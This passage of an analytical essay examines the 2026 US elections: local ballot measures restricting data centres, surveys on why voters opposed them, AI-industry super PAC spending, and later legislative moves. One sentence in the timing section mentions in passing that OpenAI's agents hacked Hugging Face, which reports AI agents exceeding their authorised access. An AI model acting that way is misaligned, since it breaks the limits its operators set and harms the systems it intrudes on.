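In the August survey, people also explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by noise and other effects on the quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). The researchers don't list extinction among the reasons. Some of the 13% may have had it in mind, since one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. But even if all of them did, they would be far fewer than those who mentioned water, noise or pollution.

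Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, heard much the same from voters. He told Capital B (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents there also complained of secrecy, because local officials had told them little about the projects.

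Many people also seem to object more to where data centres are built than to their existence. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found that 52% of 3,915 likely voters said building new data centres was bad for the country. In the NBC News exit poll, 76% said they would oppose one in their community. If both figures are right, about a quarter of voters don't think data centres are bad for the country but would still oppose one nearby. Someone who feared that AI would kill everyone would have no reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to a distant one.

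### Forty-one local votes

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. They passed 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 favouring them. The widely repeated claim that voters passed 40 of 41 measures against data centres is therefore slightly wrong, since only 27 of these results created a new rule or statement. Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures and reported similar results.

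| Measure | Result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Ban on some data centres, often only large ones | Approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month pause | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules or financial guarantees | Approved | 3 | Ohio |
| Local vote required on certain projects | Approved | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
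| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Non-binding statement of support | Defeated | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Permission to build on particular land | Defeated | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | Defeated | 1 | Ohio |
| Extra review of large projects | Defeated | 1 | North Dakota |

Opponents of data centres lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra review. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the measure also covered other large developments and would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre the town had already approved. The mayor disputes that the vote was a referendum on data centres.

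Elsewhere the margins were large. Perry, Ohio, approved its restrictions with 87% of the vote, and Sunbury banned large facilities with 79%. Edgewater, Florida, changed its charter so that only another public vote can lift its ban, according to ABC Color's *Los estadounidenses respaldaron limitar los centros de datos* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, including the mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

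These towns are not typical of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents there had already organised, often because a developer had arrived. As in the nuclear freeze votes of 1982, a large majority shows which side people preferred but doesn't measure how much they cared about the issue.

Collecting the signatures is better evidence of that, because it takes many evenings. Opponents of rezoning land for a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures and handed in 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The requirement was 35% of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor, and the signatures handed in came to about 48%. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 3% of participants signed a petition on AI and jobs that they only had to click on. The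 comparison is loose, but neighbours collecting signatures in person about a nearby building site evidently got a far better response than a link at the end of a survey.

Local organisers also had help. In Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes, a statewide coalition of lawyers and residents had worked with more than a dozen communities to write the ballot language. Nine communities used a model from Conserve Ohio, which wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The proposed amendment needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July and did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. So in the same state and year, the cause succeeded in individual towns but failed statewide, where organisers had to reach people with no project nearby. That fits both the nearby harms view and the organisation view, and I would not try to estimate how much each explains.

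The measures will do little to slow AI down. Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and a company that can't build in one town can look for another. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that existing data centres may become more valuable, because new local limits will protect them from competition. A ban gives people who voted for it to protect their town's water what they wanted, but it does very little for anyone who voted for it out of concern for humanity.

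### Races in which AI safety was an issue

The clearest contest over AI safety came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes developers of the most powerful AI systems more open about safety. He campaigned for independent safety tests and plans for a possible "kill switch" if development turned catastrophic, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

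Both sides of the AI industry had spent money on the race through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It spent more than $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, most of it from the Public First network, which has significant backing from Anthropic.

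Lasher's win doesn't show that AI safety loses elections even with twice the money. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher, which brings the two sides to roughly $18 million and $19 million. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the district's retiring congressman. Both candidates wanted to regulate AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centres.

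Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with government contracts. Bores said he had quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The group presumably thought Democratic voters would mind Palantir more than regulation. If so, even the industry's campaigners did not expect to win by arguing against AI safety.

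It is hard to tell whether the money mattered. Bores was nine points behind in an independent poll in April and within four points in May polls, some of which put him ahead, and he lost by four. Much of the spending on his side came late, so it either had little effect or only offset his opponents' spending. The race also had consequences inside the industry. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

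Overall, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when those figures appeared. These rates mostly reflect which races the groups picked. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Among competitive races in November, its allies spent the most in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

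The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote one of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. Wiener's law deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful systems, while Rutinel's 2024 law was mainly about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Their victories show that candidates who have regulated AI can win, but not that this record helped them, since Democrats also won in Texas and South Carolina that year.

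On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff, who won in Georgia by 18 points, told supporters that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could end humanity. He presented this as rich people protecting themselves from a danger they had created. The remark is evidence of what Ossoff thinks his supporters like to hear, but it doesn't show that concern about extinction won him votes, since he had many other reasons to win.

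### Bills and water, or fear of AI itself?

Voters in November may have opposed data centres because of local harms, not because they feared extinction. Alternatively, a year of alarming news may have made them afraid of AI, and data centres were the only part of it they could vote against. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as of higher energy prices. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also thinks broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, though he warns against dismissing the complaints about water and electricity as irrational.

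Some evidence supports this second reading. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to them. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used to spy on them. Telling participants that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to change their minds. Still, people who dislike a data centre near their home may come to dislike AI because of it.

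The timing supports the first reading. In April, after a dispute about a data centre, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to have a say over large tax-funded development districts. On 2 June, Monterey Park in California banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Both votes came before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon's warning of extinction spread in September. Opposition also seems to have changed little as the warnings spread. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% of people opposed data centres in their communities, almost the same as the 76% in November's exit poll. However, the two polls used different samples, and the warnings may have made existing opponents more determined without adding to their number.

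Neither reading gives much support to the view that people take their positions from party leaders. Trump told Americans to go without data centres if they wanted to live in squalor, and about half of Republicans opposed them anyway. Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the local measures. Party still mattered, since Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres in the August survey. But a ballot measure has no party label, so voters can reject a data centre without voting against their party's candidates.

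A survey experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would describe a proposed data centre to each participant, randomly varying whether it would raise local bills and use local water, and whether it would train advanced AI or store hospital records. If people object mainly to the bills and water use, the first reading is right. If they object to the AI centre even when it wouldn't raise bills or use local water, fear of AI explains some of the opposition, and researchers could ask what they fear.

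Some reporters in Ohio believe the issue brought people out to vote. Researchers could check this in election records by comparing turnout in the towns with a measure to turnout in similar towns nearby, using 2022 as a baseline. None of the polls and surveys published since the election has made this comparison.

### What legislators did next

The law had changed little by December, partly because the new Congress does not meet until January. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, said Democrats must make protecting jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and that Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

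Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. ABC News projected that Democrats would hold 54 seats, so they would have to win over at least six Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote requirement. Stopping a bill is much easier than passing one, so the group's money may be more useful in Congress than it was in the elections.

States can move faster. Conserve Ohio asked legislators to pass a twelve-month pause on new data centres before their session ends, and it is collecting signatures to put its constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centre construction. An industry group responded to the votes with a voluntary pledge to be more open and to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

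Few of these responses have anything to do with extinction. Persily told Mills's audience that existing liability law wouldn't deal adequately with that danger, and suggested testing AI systems before release and reporting incidents. But legislators who want to please voters in Piqua or Wilmington don't need to go that far. They could make data centres pay for their own electricity and water, which would reduce the complaints of most people who explained their opposition in August.
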